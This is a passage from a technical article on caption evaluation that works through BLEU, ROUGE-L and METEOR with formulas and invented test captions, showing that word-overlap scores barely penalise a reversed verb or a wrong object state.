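# Why BLEU and Other Word-Overlap Scores Mislead on Captions of Actions and Object States

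## What a caption of an action or an object state has to get right

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and video captioning is the same task for a clip. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, now do most of this work. Researchers evaluate a model's captions by comparing them with captions people have written for the same picture. The caption being tested is the candidate caption, and the one a person wrote or approved is the reference caption. Many test collections supply several references for each picture.

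Developers use automatic scores rather than have people grade every candidate because a test collection can contain thousands of pictures, and they may want new grades after each change to the model. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) reviewed 314 conference papers on English image captioning and found 71 different automatic scores. The great majority of the papers still relied on the same five: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. BLEU, which comes from machine translation research, counts the short runs of words that a candidate shares with its references. METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr are also based on shared words, so all four are overlap scores. SPICE compares simple facts that a program extracts from the captions.

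Shared words are an uncertain guide to whether a caption is true. Berger and colleagues show a picture with several valid captions that have no content word in common. Two captions can also agree in nearly every word even though one of them is false. This happens easily with captions of actions and object states, because a single word often decides whether the caption is true, such as "opening" or "closing", "full" or "empty", "on" or "off".

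How much that word matters depends on what the caption is for. A newspaper caption adds to the photograph beside it, but a caption for a blind reader has to replace the photograph. Most captioning research also aims to write captions that can replace the image. Someone who has only the caption cannot look at the picture and correct a wrong verb.

### Action claims and object states

An action claim is the part of a caption that tells who does what to which object. It has up to five components: an agent, an action, an object, a direction and a result. In "the man is closing the door of the white refrigerator", the agent is the man and the object is the door. The verb "closing" gives the other three: the door moves, it moves towards the frame, and the refrigerator ends up shut. A wrong verb can therefore make most of the claim wrong.

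*Recognizing Manipulation Actions from State-Transformations* (2019) similarly builds actions from a subject, a verb and an object, and adds a function that takes the object from a "pre-state" to a "post-state". Its example has the direction backwards, with "open fridge" taking the fridge "from opened to closed", an error that is evidently easy to miss.

A caption also has to get the direction of an action right, because many everyday actions come in opposed pairs. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a long list, including plugging in and unplugging, inserting and removing, tightening and loosening, and turning on and turning off. Both actions in a pair can involve the same agent, object and room. Common sense is not much help in catching a caption that reverses the action. *Do-Undo Bench* (2025), a test of image generation,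 contrasts "open the drawer", which "close the drawer" reverses, with "cut the paper", which typically has no reverse. A caption about someone uncutting paper would look absurd, but a false caption about a drawer looks normal because people close drawers about as often as they open them.

An object state is a condition that can change while the object remains the same object, such as open, full, sliced or switched on. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) distinguishes positional states, such as open or closed, from functional ones, such as on or off. States also come in degrees. For 404 pairs of frames from first-person video, the benchmark's annotators described the object in each frame with a noun and a condition, such as "a slightly opened door" and "a fully opened door". They described the difference between the two frames with a verb, as in "open the door".

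That grammatical split reflects a real difference, because a single frame can show a state, but showing a change of state requires a before and an after. *Learning Object State Changes in Videos* (2023) uses a language model to find such changes in narrated how-to videos, and its instructions count "we slice the pineapples" but not sliced pineapple on a table. *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of first-person video, locates a change by three points in time. *Anticipating Object State Changes in Long Procedural Videos* (Manousaki, Bacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the change as a passage from a pre-state to a post-state at a "point of no return". Both *Ego4D* and *Learning Object State Changes in Videos* define the term around changes that are hard to reverse. That is too narrow for captions, because reversible changes, such as a refrigerator door opening or closing, are the ones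 a caption can plausibly get backwards.

A single still of a half-open door shows that the door is half open, but not whether someone is opening or closing it, because the door passes through the same position either way. Shi, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation*, encountered this problem when they used a vision-language model to describe robot recordings. In a single frame, an opening drawer looked the same as a closing one, down to the posture of the robot's arm. They therefore showed the model five frames together, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the movement. The model then returned a part and a direction, such as the drawer handle and "outward". Other stills may contain a clue, such as a person stepping back with a carton of milk, but a captioner who writes "closing" under a still of only a half-open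 door is guessing from what usually happens.

Video contains the missing evidence, but models do not always use it. A clip of someone opening a door, played backwards, shows someone closing it. *ArrowGEV* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, still located the original event in reversed clips where it no longer took place. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read the same model's internal signals. A classifier could tell forward from reversed video 73.1 per cent of the time using signals from the part that processes images, but 53.0 per cent of the time using signals from near the end of the language part. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The paper interprets this as a sign that expectations about how events normally go override the visual information.

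In *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), people judged whether videos were playing forwards or backwards with roughly 80 to 100 per cent accuracy across all kinds of motion, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 61.1 per cent. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these figures don't indicate current error rates. They still show that models get direction wrong on real video, and a caption score should be able to catch that mistake.

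### Who relies on such captions

Some robots store their memories as captions. In Anwar, Welsh and colleagues' *ReMEmbR* (2024), a model captions every few seconds of what a robot's camera sees, and the system stores each caption with a time and a position. When someone later asks a question, a language model searches the stored captions and answers, or picks a place for the robot to drive to. The model writes the captions before anyone asks the question, so any detail may turn out to matter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recounts how a request for a soda machine sent the robot to a water fountain, because the stored caption called the fountain a "silver machine". A caption that got an object's state wrong, rather than the object itself, would mislead the robot in the same way. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes object states and completed actions among the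 facts a robot needs from a caption.

Wearable assistants, which watch what a person's hands are doing, face a similar problem over longer periods. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CapMem*, had twelve models caption first-person videos and then answer questions from those captions alone. On videos longer than 20 minutes, with one caption for every 30 seconds, ten of the twelve did better this way than when working directly from video frames. This is a good practical reason to use captions in place of the recording, but an object, an attribute or a brief action missing from the captions may be missing from the answers too.

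Suppose the wearer of such an assistant is on a train and asks, "Did I leave the refrigerator open?" He had closed it, but the last caption about it reads "the man is opening the door of the white refrigerator". Only one of the ten words, "opening", is wrong. The caption has the right man, door, refrigerator and colour, but the assistant tells him the refrigerator is open, and he gets off at the next station to go back. If he had left it open and the caption said "closing", he would stay on the train and the food would spoil.

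Blind and low-vision people depend on the same kind of fact. *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes cooks who are unsure whether they have missed a step or when it is safe to move on. The answer often depends on the condition of the food, such as whether the onions are chopped or the meat has browned, but existing tools mostly report which objects are present. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product captions, notes that blind and low-vision people can find errors in descriptions hard to identify, and that inaccuracies in everyday tasks can affect health and safety.

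When video search relies on captions, a closing action captioned as "opening" comes up in searches for "opening" but not in searches for "closing".

### Three demands on a score

These uses suggest what a caption score has to do.

A caption's score should fall when the caption makes a false claim. A small fall is not enough if a harmless change of wording lowers the score just as much, because readers then can't tell from the score which of the two has happened. The useful test is whether the false caption scores lower than a true caption that differs from the reference by about as much.

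A score should also stay the same when only the wording changes. "Shutting" and "closing" describe the same event, and "fridge" and "refrigerator" name the same object. A score that drops after such substitutions measures how closely the captioner's vocabulary matches the reference writer's.

A metric should also detect what a caption leaves out, because a captioner can avoid falsehood by being vague, and vague captions fail people too. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs. One user found that it could recognise a thermostat on the wall but left out the temperature setting, which was what she needed. In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) found the same problem with robots that have to explain their own failures. An ordinary captioning model described one scene as "a robot is holding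 a bowl in a kitchen", which was true but omitted the open refrigerator door. Explanations that relied on such captions were the worst of all the variants they tested.

Falsehood and omission correspond to two common measures of captions, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a candidate's content that matches the reference, or the picture if the score uses it. Recall is the share of what belongs in the caption that the candidate includes. A candidate that consists of one true remark has perfect precision and poor recall. Both measures depend on what counts as a unit of content. If the unit is the word, a false verb is one small error among many correct words, but if the unit is the action claim, the same verb makes the whole unit wrong.

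It is harder to decide which facts a caption should include. The colour of the refrigerator matters to someone shopping for one and hardly at all to the man on the train. By convention, a candidate should mention whatever the writers of the references mentioned. *VIABLE* (2026), a test of assistance for blind users, treats a wrong state and the omission of important visible evidence as separate failures. Yang and colleagues rank the two, preferring a caption that contains less to one that misleads. That seems right for actions and states, because a user who knows that a fact is missing can ask again or go and check, while a user with a false caption has no reason to.

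### The test captions

We can try each score on the same few invented captions. The references are true descriptions of three imaginary clips, and each candidate is a true or false description of the same clip as its reference.

| Reference | Candidate | Truth | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man is closing the door of the white refrigerator | the man is opening the door of the white refrigerator | false | direction and result |
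| | the man is shutting the door of the white refrigerator | true | wording only |
| | someone shuts the fridge | true | wording, and some details are missing |
| the man walks away and leaves the kitchen drawer open | the man walks away and leaves the kitchen drawer closed | false | object state |
| the woman hands the knife to the man | the man hands the knife to the woman | false | who gives and who receives |

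Five candidates of this kind can show how a score is calculated and whether it separates a true caption from a false one, but not how often it goes wrong.

The refrigerator captions matter most. "Opening" and "shutting" each replace the same single word of the reference, but "opening" makes the caption false and "shutting" only rewords it, so a good score has to separate them clearly. "Someone shuts the fridge" is harder to rank. It is true and gets the action right, but it omits that the person is a man and that the refrigerator is white, so a score may fairly deduct something. It should still rank above the "opening" caption, which would have made the man on the train go home unnecessarily.

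In the drawer caption, the last word gives the wrong state for the drawer after the man's action. The knife candidate uses the same eight words as its reference, but in a different order, which changes who ends up holding the knife.

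## How BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are computed

Researchers at IBM devised BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", to compare machine translation systems, years before anyone used it on captions. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed it as a cheap substitute for human evaluations, which could take weeks or months.

BLEU is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. It therefore requires good human translations and a way to measure closeness. It does not use the original sentence or, when researchers apply it to captions, the picture.

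### Counting matches

BLEU measures how close a candidate is to its references by the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that they share. The simplest way to do this is ordinary precision, which is the number of words in the candidate that occur in any reference, divided by the total number of words in the candidate. Papineni and colleagues show the flaw in this measure with the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Since "the" occurs in the references, all seven words count as matches, and the precision is a perfect 7/7.

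BLEU prevents this by clipping the counts. A word counts as matched only as often as it occurs in the single reference that uses it most. The first reference contains "the" twice, so the precision drops to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer n-grams. Neither reference contains "the the", so the 2-gram precision is 0. A match can be anywhere in the sentence. Papineni and colleagues regard single-word matches as a sign that a translation has the right content, and longer matches as a sign that it is fluent.

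For a whole test corpus, BLEU adds up the counts from all sentences before dividing:

pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all candidates) / (n-grams in all candidates)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ the precision for 2-grams, and so on. Because BLEU sums the counts over all sentences before dividing, a sentence with no matching 4-gram only lowers p₄ a little.

### From precision to a score

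Precision falls steeply as n grows, because longer sequences are harder to match. In an ordinary average the single-word precision would outweigh the others, so BLEU uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root. Halving any one of them lowers the result by 16 per cent. Papineni and colleagues stopped at 4-grams because that agreed best with their judges, although stopping at 3 or 5 worked about as well.

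Precision alone favours short candidates. The candidate "of the" has perfect precision for both single words and 2-grams when scored against three full-length references. Recall is the usual remedy, but it is awkward with several references because a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of their words than "I always do" but is a worse translation.

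BLEU leaves recall out for this reason and has a brevity penalty instead, which lowers the score when the candidates are too short. Overlong candidates need no such penalty, since their surplus words already lower the precision. The full formula is:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The sum Σ runs over n from 1 to N, which is normally 4. Each pₙ is the clipped precision defined above, and wₙ is its weight, normally 1/N. The logarithm and the exponential function exp together give the geometric mean of the precisions. The brevity penalty, BP, depends on c, the total number of words in the candidates, and r, the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each candidate. A 12-word candidate is therefore long enough if its references have 12, 15 and 17 words. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.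 BLEU applies the penalty to the corpus as a whole, so one short candidate has little effect on the score.

The result lies between 0 and 1, although many papers multiply it by 100.

### A worked example

This example uses a corpus of one pair, the reference "a small dog sleeps on the red sofa next to the window" and the candidate "a dog sleeps on the red sofa by the window".

| n | n-grams in candidate | Matched | Unmatched | Precision |
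|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | by | 0.900 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | a dog; sofa by; by the | 0.667 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | a dog sleeps; red sofa by; sofa by the; by the window | 0.500 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | a dog sleeps on; the red sofa by; red sofa by the; sofa by the window | 0.429 |

Both captions contain "the" twice, so clipping changes nothing. The product of the four precisions is 0.129, and its fourth root is 0.599. The candidate has 10 words and the reference has 12, which gives a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 12/10), or 0.819. The BLEU score is 0.819 × 0.599 = 0.490.

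The candidate loses half the possible score although everything in it agrees with the reference. Leaving out "small" leaves three n-grams without a match and shortens the caption. Writing "by" for "next to" leaves nine without a match, because the word belongs to several overlapping n-grams, and also shortens the caption by a word.

### The evidence of 2002

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news stories translated into English by three commercial programs and two people. One of the people was a native speaker of English, and the other had native proficiency in neither Chinese nor English. On about 500 sentences with two references each, the programs scored 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093, and the people scored 0.193 and 0.257. With four references, the better human translator's score rose to 0.347.

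To compare BLEU with human judgement, the researchers drew a random subset of the Chinese sentences and paired each with its five translations, making 250 pairs. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese living in the United States rated every translation from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five systems in the same order as the judges did. Its correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

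These figures are very high, but each rests on only five points, some of them far apart. The weaker human translator scored about twice as high as the best program, so a much cruder measure could have told them apart. BLEU's correct ordering of the two best programs is more impressive, because they were close. The 0.99 comes from English-speaking judges who rated only readability and fluency, so it can't show whether BLEU detects a fluent mistranslation. The 0.96 is more useful for judging accuracy, because it comes from Chinese speakers who could read the originals.

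Papineni and colleagues write that BLEU "only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test corpus", so its score for a single sentence may not match. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" gets a much lower score if all the references have "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out between systems, because BLEU is applied to every system in the same way and the references come from translators with different styles.

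That argument is reasonable for accidents of wording, which affect all systems more or less equally. It doesn't apply to a mistake that one system makes more often than another and that hardly changes the n-gram counts. A larger corpus would contain more of those mistakes, but they would still barely affect the score.

### Zero counts in single captions

Judging whether a particular caption is right requires a score for that caption. BLEU's geometric mean is a problem here because it is zero whenever any of the four precisions is zero.

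The candidate "a little dog sleeps on a red sofa" shares six of its eight words with the same reference as before, since clipping allows only one "a". Three of its seven 2-grams and one of its six 3-grams match, but none of its 4-grams do. Its BLEU score is therefore 0, the same as for a caption that shares no words with the reference. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point to such zero and low counts as one reason BLEU works less well on single sentences, or with only one reference.

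The usual fix is smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small positive number. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven smoothing methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. The simplest replaces a count of zero with a fixed value, which they set at 0.1. A widely used official scoring script replaces the first zero with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on. Another method adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for all n-grams longer than one word. For the caption about the little dog on the red sofa, the fixed value gives a BLEU score of 0.11, the official script 0.16 and the add-one method 0.22. Without smoothing the score is 0, so the same caption can get four different BLEU scores depending on a software setting.

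Chen and Cherry then checked how often the translation people preferred in a pair also had the higher score. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the score orders every pair as people do and 0 if it matches their preference in half the pairs. For translations into English, τ was 0.165 without smoothing and 0.236 with the best method, which correspond to matches in about 58 and 62 of every 100 pairs. Smoothing removes the meaningless zeros, but the score is still a weak guide to any one sentence. The choice of method made little difference when Chen and Cherry averaged the sentence scores for each system.

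### ROUGE-L: words in the same order

ROUGE is a family of scores first used to evaluate summaries. Captioning uses ROUGE-L, which Lin and Och (2004) applied to translation in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence*. Besides its zero scores, they criticized BLEU for using a brevity penalty instead of recall and for ignoring sentence structure.

Their example of the last problem has the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three words and one 2-gram with the reference, so a BLEU score limited to single words and 2-grams is the same for both, even though the second candidate reverses who killed whom.

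ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with or without gaps. For "police kill the gunman" this is "police the gunman", three words of four, and the score is 0.75. For the reversed sentence it is only "the gunman", and the score is 0.5. If L is the length of this subsequence in words, the calculation is:

P = L / (words in candidate)

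R = L / (words in reference)

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

P is precision, R is recall, and β sets the weight given to recall. With β at 1 the two count equally, as in the police example, and a larger β favours recall. Captioning uses a β of 1.2. The caption about the dog by the window shares nine words with the reference in the same order, so P is 0.9, R is 0.75 and ROUGE-L is 0.805. The unmatched "by" lowers ROUGE-L much less than it lowered BLEU, because ROUGE-L does not require matching words to be adjacent. When there are several references, ROUGE-L takes the highest precision and the highest recall, even if they come from different references.

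Sensitivity to word order helps with captions of actions, but it has limits. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, although it has the right killer and victim, because ROUGE-L counts only one longest common subsequence, which here has two words. ROUGE-L also does not match "kill" with "killed", although they are forms of the same verb.

### METEOR: stems and synonyms

*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) addresses that last problem by pairing the words of the two sentences before computing anything. Each word can have at most one partner. The program first pairs identical words, then any remaining words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers". Finally, it pairs synonyms using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. If several pairings cover equally many words, the program chooses the one with the fewest crossings, so that the word order is as similar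 as possible.

Precision P is then the share of the candidate's words that have a partner, and recall R is the same share for the reference. METEOR combines them with most of the weight on recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

So far this ignores word order. The program therefore groups the paired words into chunks, using as few as it can. The words of a chunk are next to each other and in the same order in both sentences. The more chunks there are, the more scattered the matches, and the larger the penalty:

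Penalty = 0.5 · (chunks / paired words)³

METEOR = Fmean · (1 − Penalty)

If no two paired words stay together, the penalty halves the score. The caption of the dog by the window has nine paired words in three chunks: "a", "dog sleeps on the red sofa" and "the window". Its Fmean is 0.763 and its penalty is 0.019, which gives a METEOR score of 0.749. With several references, METEOR uses the one that gives the highest score.

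Banerjee and Lavie compared the scores on seven systems that translated Chinese into English. When averaged for each system, METEOR scores had a correlation of 0.964 with human ratings, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Recall alone reached 0.941, so Papineni and colleagues had evidently weakened BLEU considerably by leaving it out. On single sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331 for translations from Chinese and 0.347 for those from Arabic.

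Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, later replaced the fixed numbers in the formula with adjustable ones and tuned them to fit human ratings. Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe the version later used for captioning. This version also matches phrases listed as paraphrases in a table, and it gives content words more weight than function words such as "the". In English, an identical word gets full credit, a synonym 0.8, and a shared stem or a paraphrase 0.6.

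The penalty also changed, to 0.6 times the fifth root of the ratio of chunks to paired words. With three chunks, the dog caption now loses 48 per cent of its score, compared with 2 per cent under the original formula. A METEOR score is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

### How the scores came to captioning

BLEU scores from different papers can be just as hard to compare, mainly because papers differ in tokenisation, the step that cuts a text into the units to be counted. If the program leaves a full stop attached to the last word of one caption, "window." won't match "window" in another.

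Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system's output after preparing the text in several common ways. On the 100-point scale, the scores differed by about 1 point on average and by as much as 1.8, which is more than the gain many papers report for a new method. Ignoring capital letters raised one German-to-English score from 33.0 to 34.2. For English-to-Finnish, adding a second reference raised the score for the same translations from 22.04 to 25.25. Because papers often omitted these settings, Post released SacreBLEU, which handles the tokenisation itself and prints a line recording the settings.

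Captioning researchers had already met this problem and addressed it with a central server. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected captions for COCO, a large set of photographs of everyday scenes. Most pictures received five reference captions, and 5,000 of the test pictures received forty. Researchers uploaded their models' captions to the server, which kept the test references private, tokenised all captions the same way and removed punctuation. It returned BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, where the number is the length of the longest n-gram counted, along with ROUGE-L, METEOR and a version of CIDEr, a score that gives rarer n-grams more weight.

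The server made these scores standard in the field. The survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) described COCO as the most commonly used captioning dataset. Anyone can now install the scoring code from PyPI, in the package *MS-COCO Caption Evaluation for Python 3*, and run it on other captions.

Shared code makes results easier to compare, but its oddities carry over into the papers that use it. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, found that only 20 per cent of 2,834 papers reporting ROUGE gave enough detail to reproduce the scores. Chen and colleagues present the β of 1.2 as the usual choice for favouring recall. Grusky instead traces it to an apparent misunderstanding of two settings in the original ROUGE program, which led nearly every captioning paper to report this variant by accident. In a test on about 13,000 news summaries, the ROUGE-L scores from the COCO code differed from those of the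 original program every time.

Chen and colleagues also collected one extra human caption for each test picture and scored it as if a model had written it. With five references, these captions scored 0.217 on BLEU-4, 0.252 on METEOR and 0.484 on ROUGE-L. On the pictures with forty references, they scored 0.471 on BLEU-4. A low score is therefore normal even for a human caption, in large part because there are too few references to match.

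Chen and colleagues didn't test the scores against human ratings of captions, but they hoped to add such ratings every year, partly to find out which scores match human judgment. They did warn that BLEU performs poorly on individual sentences.

They also instructed the caption writers to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out anything that might have happened before or after the photograph. A writer following these instructions may well mention a state, such as an open drawer, but has little reason to mention the earlier action of opening it.

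## Why a wrong verb or state costs so little overlap

An overlap score compares words as strings of letters. When the reference verb is "closing", BLEU treats "opening" and "shutting" as equal mismatches, although the first is its opposite and the second its synonym. The truth of an action claim often depends on that one word. If a caption otherwise copies its reference, a verb that reverses the action leaves as many n-grams unmatched as a verb that only rewords it, so the two captions get the same score.

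This always holds for BLEU and ROUGE-L because their formulas contain only matches and lengths. METEOR partly avoids the problem by using a list of synonyms.

### The price of one word

Suppose a candidate of L words copies its reference except for one word, which the reference does not contain. The candidate has L − n + 1 n-grams of length n. If the wrong word has at least three words on either side, it belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. None of these match and all the others do, so the precision is:

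pₙ = 1 − n/(L − n + 1)

In the refrigerator caption, "closing" is the fourth of ten words, the earliest position at which a word falls in four 4-grams. Replacing it gives precisions of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7 for 1-grams through 4-grams. Their product is 0.1875, and the fourth root of that, 0.658, is the BLEU score. The brevity penalty does not apply because the captions are equally long.

The score does not depend on what the new word means. "The man is eating the door of the white refrigerator" also scores 0.658, and so does "the man is closing a door of the white refrigerator", which only changes "the" to "a".

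One wrong word lowers the score by a third, to 0.658. "Shutting" lowers it by the same amount even though it is accurate, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the caption is false.

A wrong word at the end lowers the score much less, because it belongs to only one n-gram of each length. The precisions are then 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7, which multiply to 6/10 and give a score of 0.880. English often puts an object's state in that position, as in "the light is off" or "leaves the kitchen drawer open". In a ten-word caption, a wrong state at the end lowers the score about a third as much as a wrong verb in the middle, purely because of its position.

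A wrong word also lowers the scores less as captions get longer. For an error well inside a caption of L words, the product of the four n-gram precisions simplifies to (L − 5)(L − 7) / (L(L − 2)), and BLEU-4 is the fourth root of that product. ROUGE-L is (L − 1)/L wherever the error is.

| Words in caption | BLEU-4, error well inside | BLEU-4, last word wrong | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
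| 20 | 0.858 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| 40 | 0.934 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| 80 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

The wrong word "opening" would mislead the man on the train just as badly in an 80-word description as in a ten-word one, but it lowers the longer description's score by 3 points out of 100 and the shorter one's by 34. Two people describing the same kitchen in 80 words would differ in dozens of harmless ways, and those differences would lower the score by far more than 3 points.

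An added detail can lower the score even less. In *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016) scored a caption of a man in a small boat on a lake, then added "at sunset" to it. BLEU stayed at 0.45, and it would have done so even if the photo had been taken at noon. The extra words matched nothing in the reference captions, but they made the caption long enough to avoid the brevity penalty.

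### Scores for the test captions

The table gives the scores of the five test captions, each against its single reference. BLEU-4 is unsmoothed, ROUGE-L uses the captioning β of 1.2, and METEOR uses the original 2005 formula.

| Candidate | Truth | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man is opening the door of the white refrigerator | false | 0.900 | 0.658 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
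| the man is shutting the door of the white refrigerator | true | 0.900 | 0.658 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| someone shuts the fridge | true | 0.056 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.199 |
| the man walks away and leaves the kitchen drawer closed | false | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| the man hands the knife to the woman | false | 1.000 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.938 |

METEOR is the only one of the three metrics that scores "opening" and "shutting" differently. It counts WordNet synonyms as matches, and WordNet lists "shut" but not "open" as a synonym of "close", so the "shutting" caption scores as high as an exact copy of the reference.

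The later version used for captioning keeps this separation. With "the", "is" and "of" as function words, its published formula gives 0.60 for "shutting" and 0.47 for "opening". Its paraphrase table should also rarely match opposites, because Denkowski and Lavie build it from bilingual texts by pairing English phrases that translate the same foreign phrase.

This is an advantage over BLEU, but only for words covered by the word lists. When Kilickaya and colleagues wrote "guy" for "man" and "vest" for "jacket" in the boat caption, METEOR fell from 0.28 to 0.17 and BLEU fell from 0.45 to 0.20. The 2005 METEOR formula also gives "closing a door" and "opening the door" the same score, 0.895. The later version reduces this problem by giving a content word three times the weight of a function word.

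"Someone shuts the fridge" does worst on every score. It shares only the word "the" with the reference. METEOR also matches "shuts" with "closing", but it doesn't match "fridge" with "refrigerator", because WordNet lists "fridge" as a synonym of "electric refrigerator", a kind of refrigerator. Even with that match, the caption's METEOR score would be only 0.272. All three scores therefore place this true caption far below the false "opening" one. Readers would probably disagree with this ranking. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that people often prefer a correct caption to a more specific one.

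*Video Description*, a survey by Aafaq, Mian and colleagues (2018), has a similar case, though it uses the example to show the effect of length. In the reference caption, an elderly man is playing piano in front of a crowd. A long candidate in which he is "showing how to play piano" scores 0.47 on BLEU, although it changes the performance into a lesson. "A man is playing piano" has the same action as the reference but scores 0.12. METEOR and ROUGE-L also score the long candidate higher.

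The knife caption gets a perfect BLEU-1 because it uses exactly the same words as its reference. Only one of its seven 2-grams, "man hands", is missing from the reference. Its METEOR score is 0.938, higher than that of the caption with "opening", even though the knife caption has the wrong person holding the knife. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L drop more because both depend on word order.

The scores change just as much when the word order changes but the meaning doesn't. "The man gets the knife from the woman" is a true description of the same clip, with the other person as the subject. It scores 0 on BLEU-4, 0.500 on ROUGE-L and 0.533 on METEOR, so all three metrics score the false caption higher. In the boat example, Kilickaya and colleagues moved "in a small boat on a lake" to the front of the sentence. BLEU fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and ROUGE-L from 0.67 to 0.38, although the meaning stayed the same.

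### Blocks in any order, words of any meaning

Translation researchers noticed early how many different sentences can share a BLEU score. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, took a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks, of whose 2-grams 10 matched the references. They cut the sentence wherever two neighbouring words did not form a matching 2-gram, which gave eight blocks. Every matching n-gram lies inside a block, so a program can put the blocks in any order without losing a match. Eight blocks have 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 orders. In general, a candidate of k words with b matching 2-grams has at least

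(k − b)!

versions that score as well as the original or better. For some sentences from one of the best systems in a 2005 competition, the number exceeded 10⁷³.

The "opening" caption has ten words and seven matching 2-grams, so it splits into three blocks, which can be arranged in six orders. One of these, "the door of the white refrigerator opening the man is", also scores 0.658. Word order does not affect BLEU-1. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) swapped the order of 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the words in human captions and found that BLEU-1 could not distinguish between the three levels.

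Scrambled captions are a minor concern today because current models write fluent sentences. Callison-Burch and colleagues also note that fewer reorderings receive the same score as a candidate gets closer to its reference. Their argument about substitution matters more for captions of actions because it applies to fluent sentences that are nearly right. Once a word has failed to match, any other unmatched word can replace it without changing the score. The translation above contained "when" and "taken", which appear in none of the references. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that "black" and "helicopters" would have scored the same in their place.

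BLEU also gives every word the same weight. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that omitting a content word lowers the score no more than omitting a function word. Dropping the verb from a caption lowers its score about as much as dropping an article, though the exact loss depends on where the word was in the sentence.

Their paper includes a real translation that loses an action this way. According to the reference, Kharazi, the Iranian foreign minister, would boycott a conference. One system's translation omits this, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept. Another system's translation, with "will not attend", got 5 and 4. The first translation matched 27 words and ten 4-grams, and the second matched 24 words and twelve 4-grams. The two are about equal by n-gram counts because "will not attend" gets no credit for meaning the same as "would boycott".

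Stock phrases make matters worse, since they supply long matches that have little to do with the picture. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, compare two captions from COCO:

- A young girl standing on top of a tennis court.
- A giraffe standing on top of a green field.

Apart from the first "a", the girl and giraffe captions share only "standing on top of a". With the girl caption as the reference, the giraffe caption matches six of its nine words, four of eight 2-grams, three of seven 3-grams and two of six 4-grams. After a small brevity penalty, its BLEU-4 is 0.418. The extra human captions on the COCO server scored about half that with five references, though that score is for a whole test set, not a single caption.

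Anderson and colleagues contrast this pair with two captions of the same picture, one describing a pot of "diced veggies" and the other a pan of "chopped vegetables". The captions have no words in common, so BLEU is 0, even though both correctly give the state of the vegetables. They conclude that n-gram overlap is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two sentences to mean the same.

### More references

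One could object that testing BLEU with a single reference is unfair because it was designed for several. If a second person had written "the man is shutting the door of the white refrigerator", the "shutting" candidate would score 1 and the "opening" candidate would stay at 0.658, so BLEU would separate the right caption from the wrong one as a good score should.

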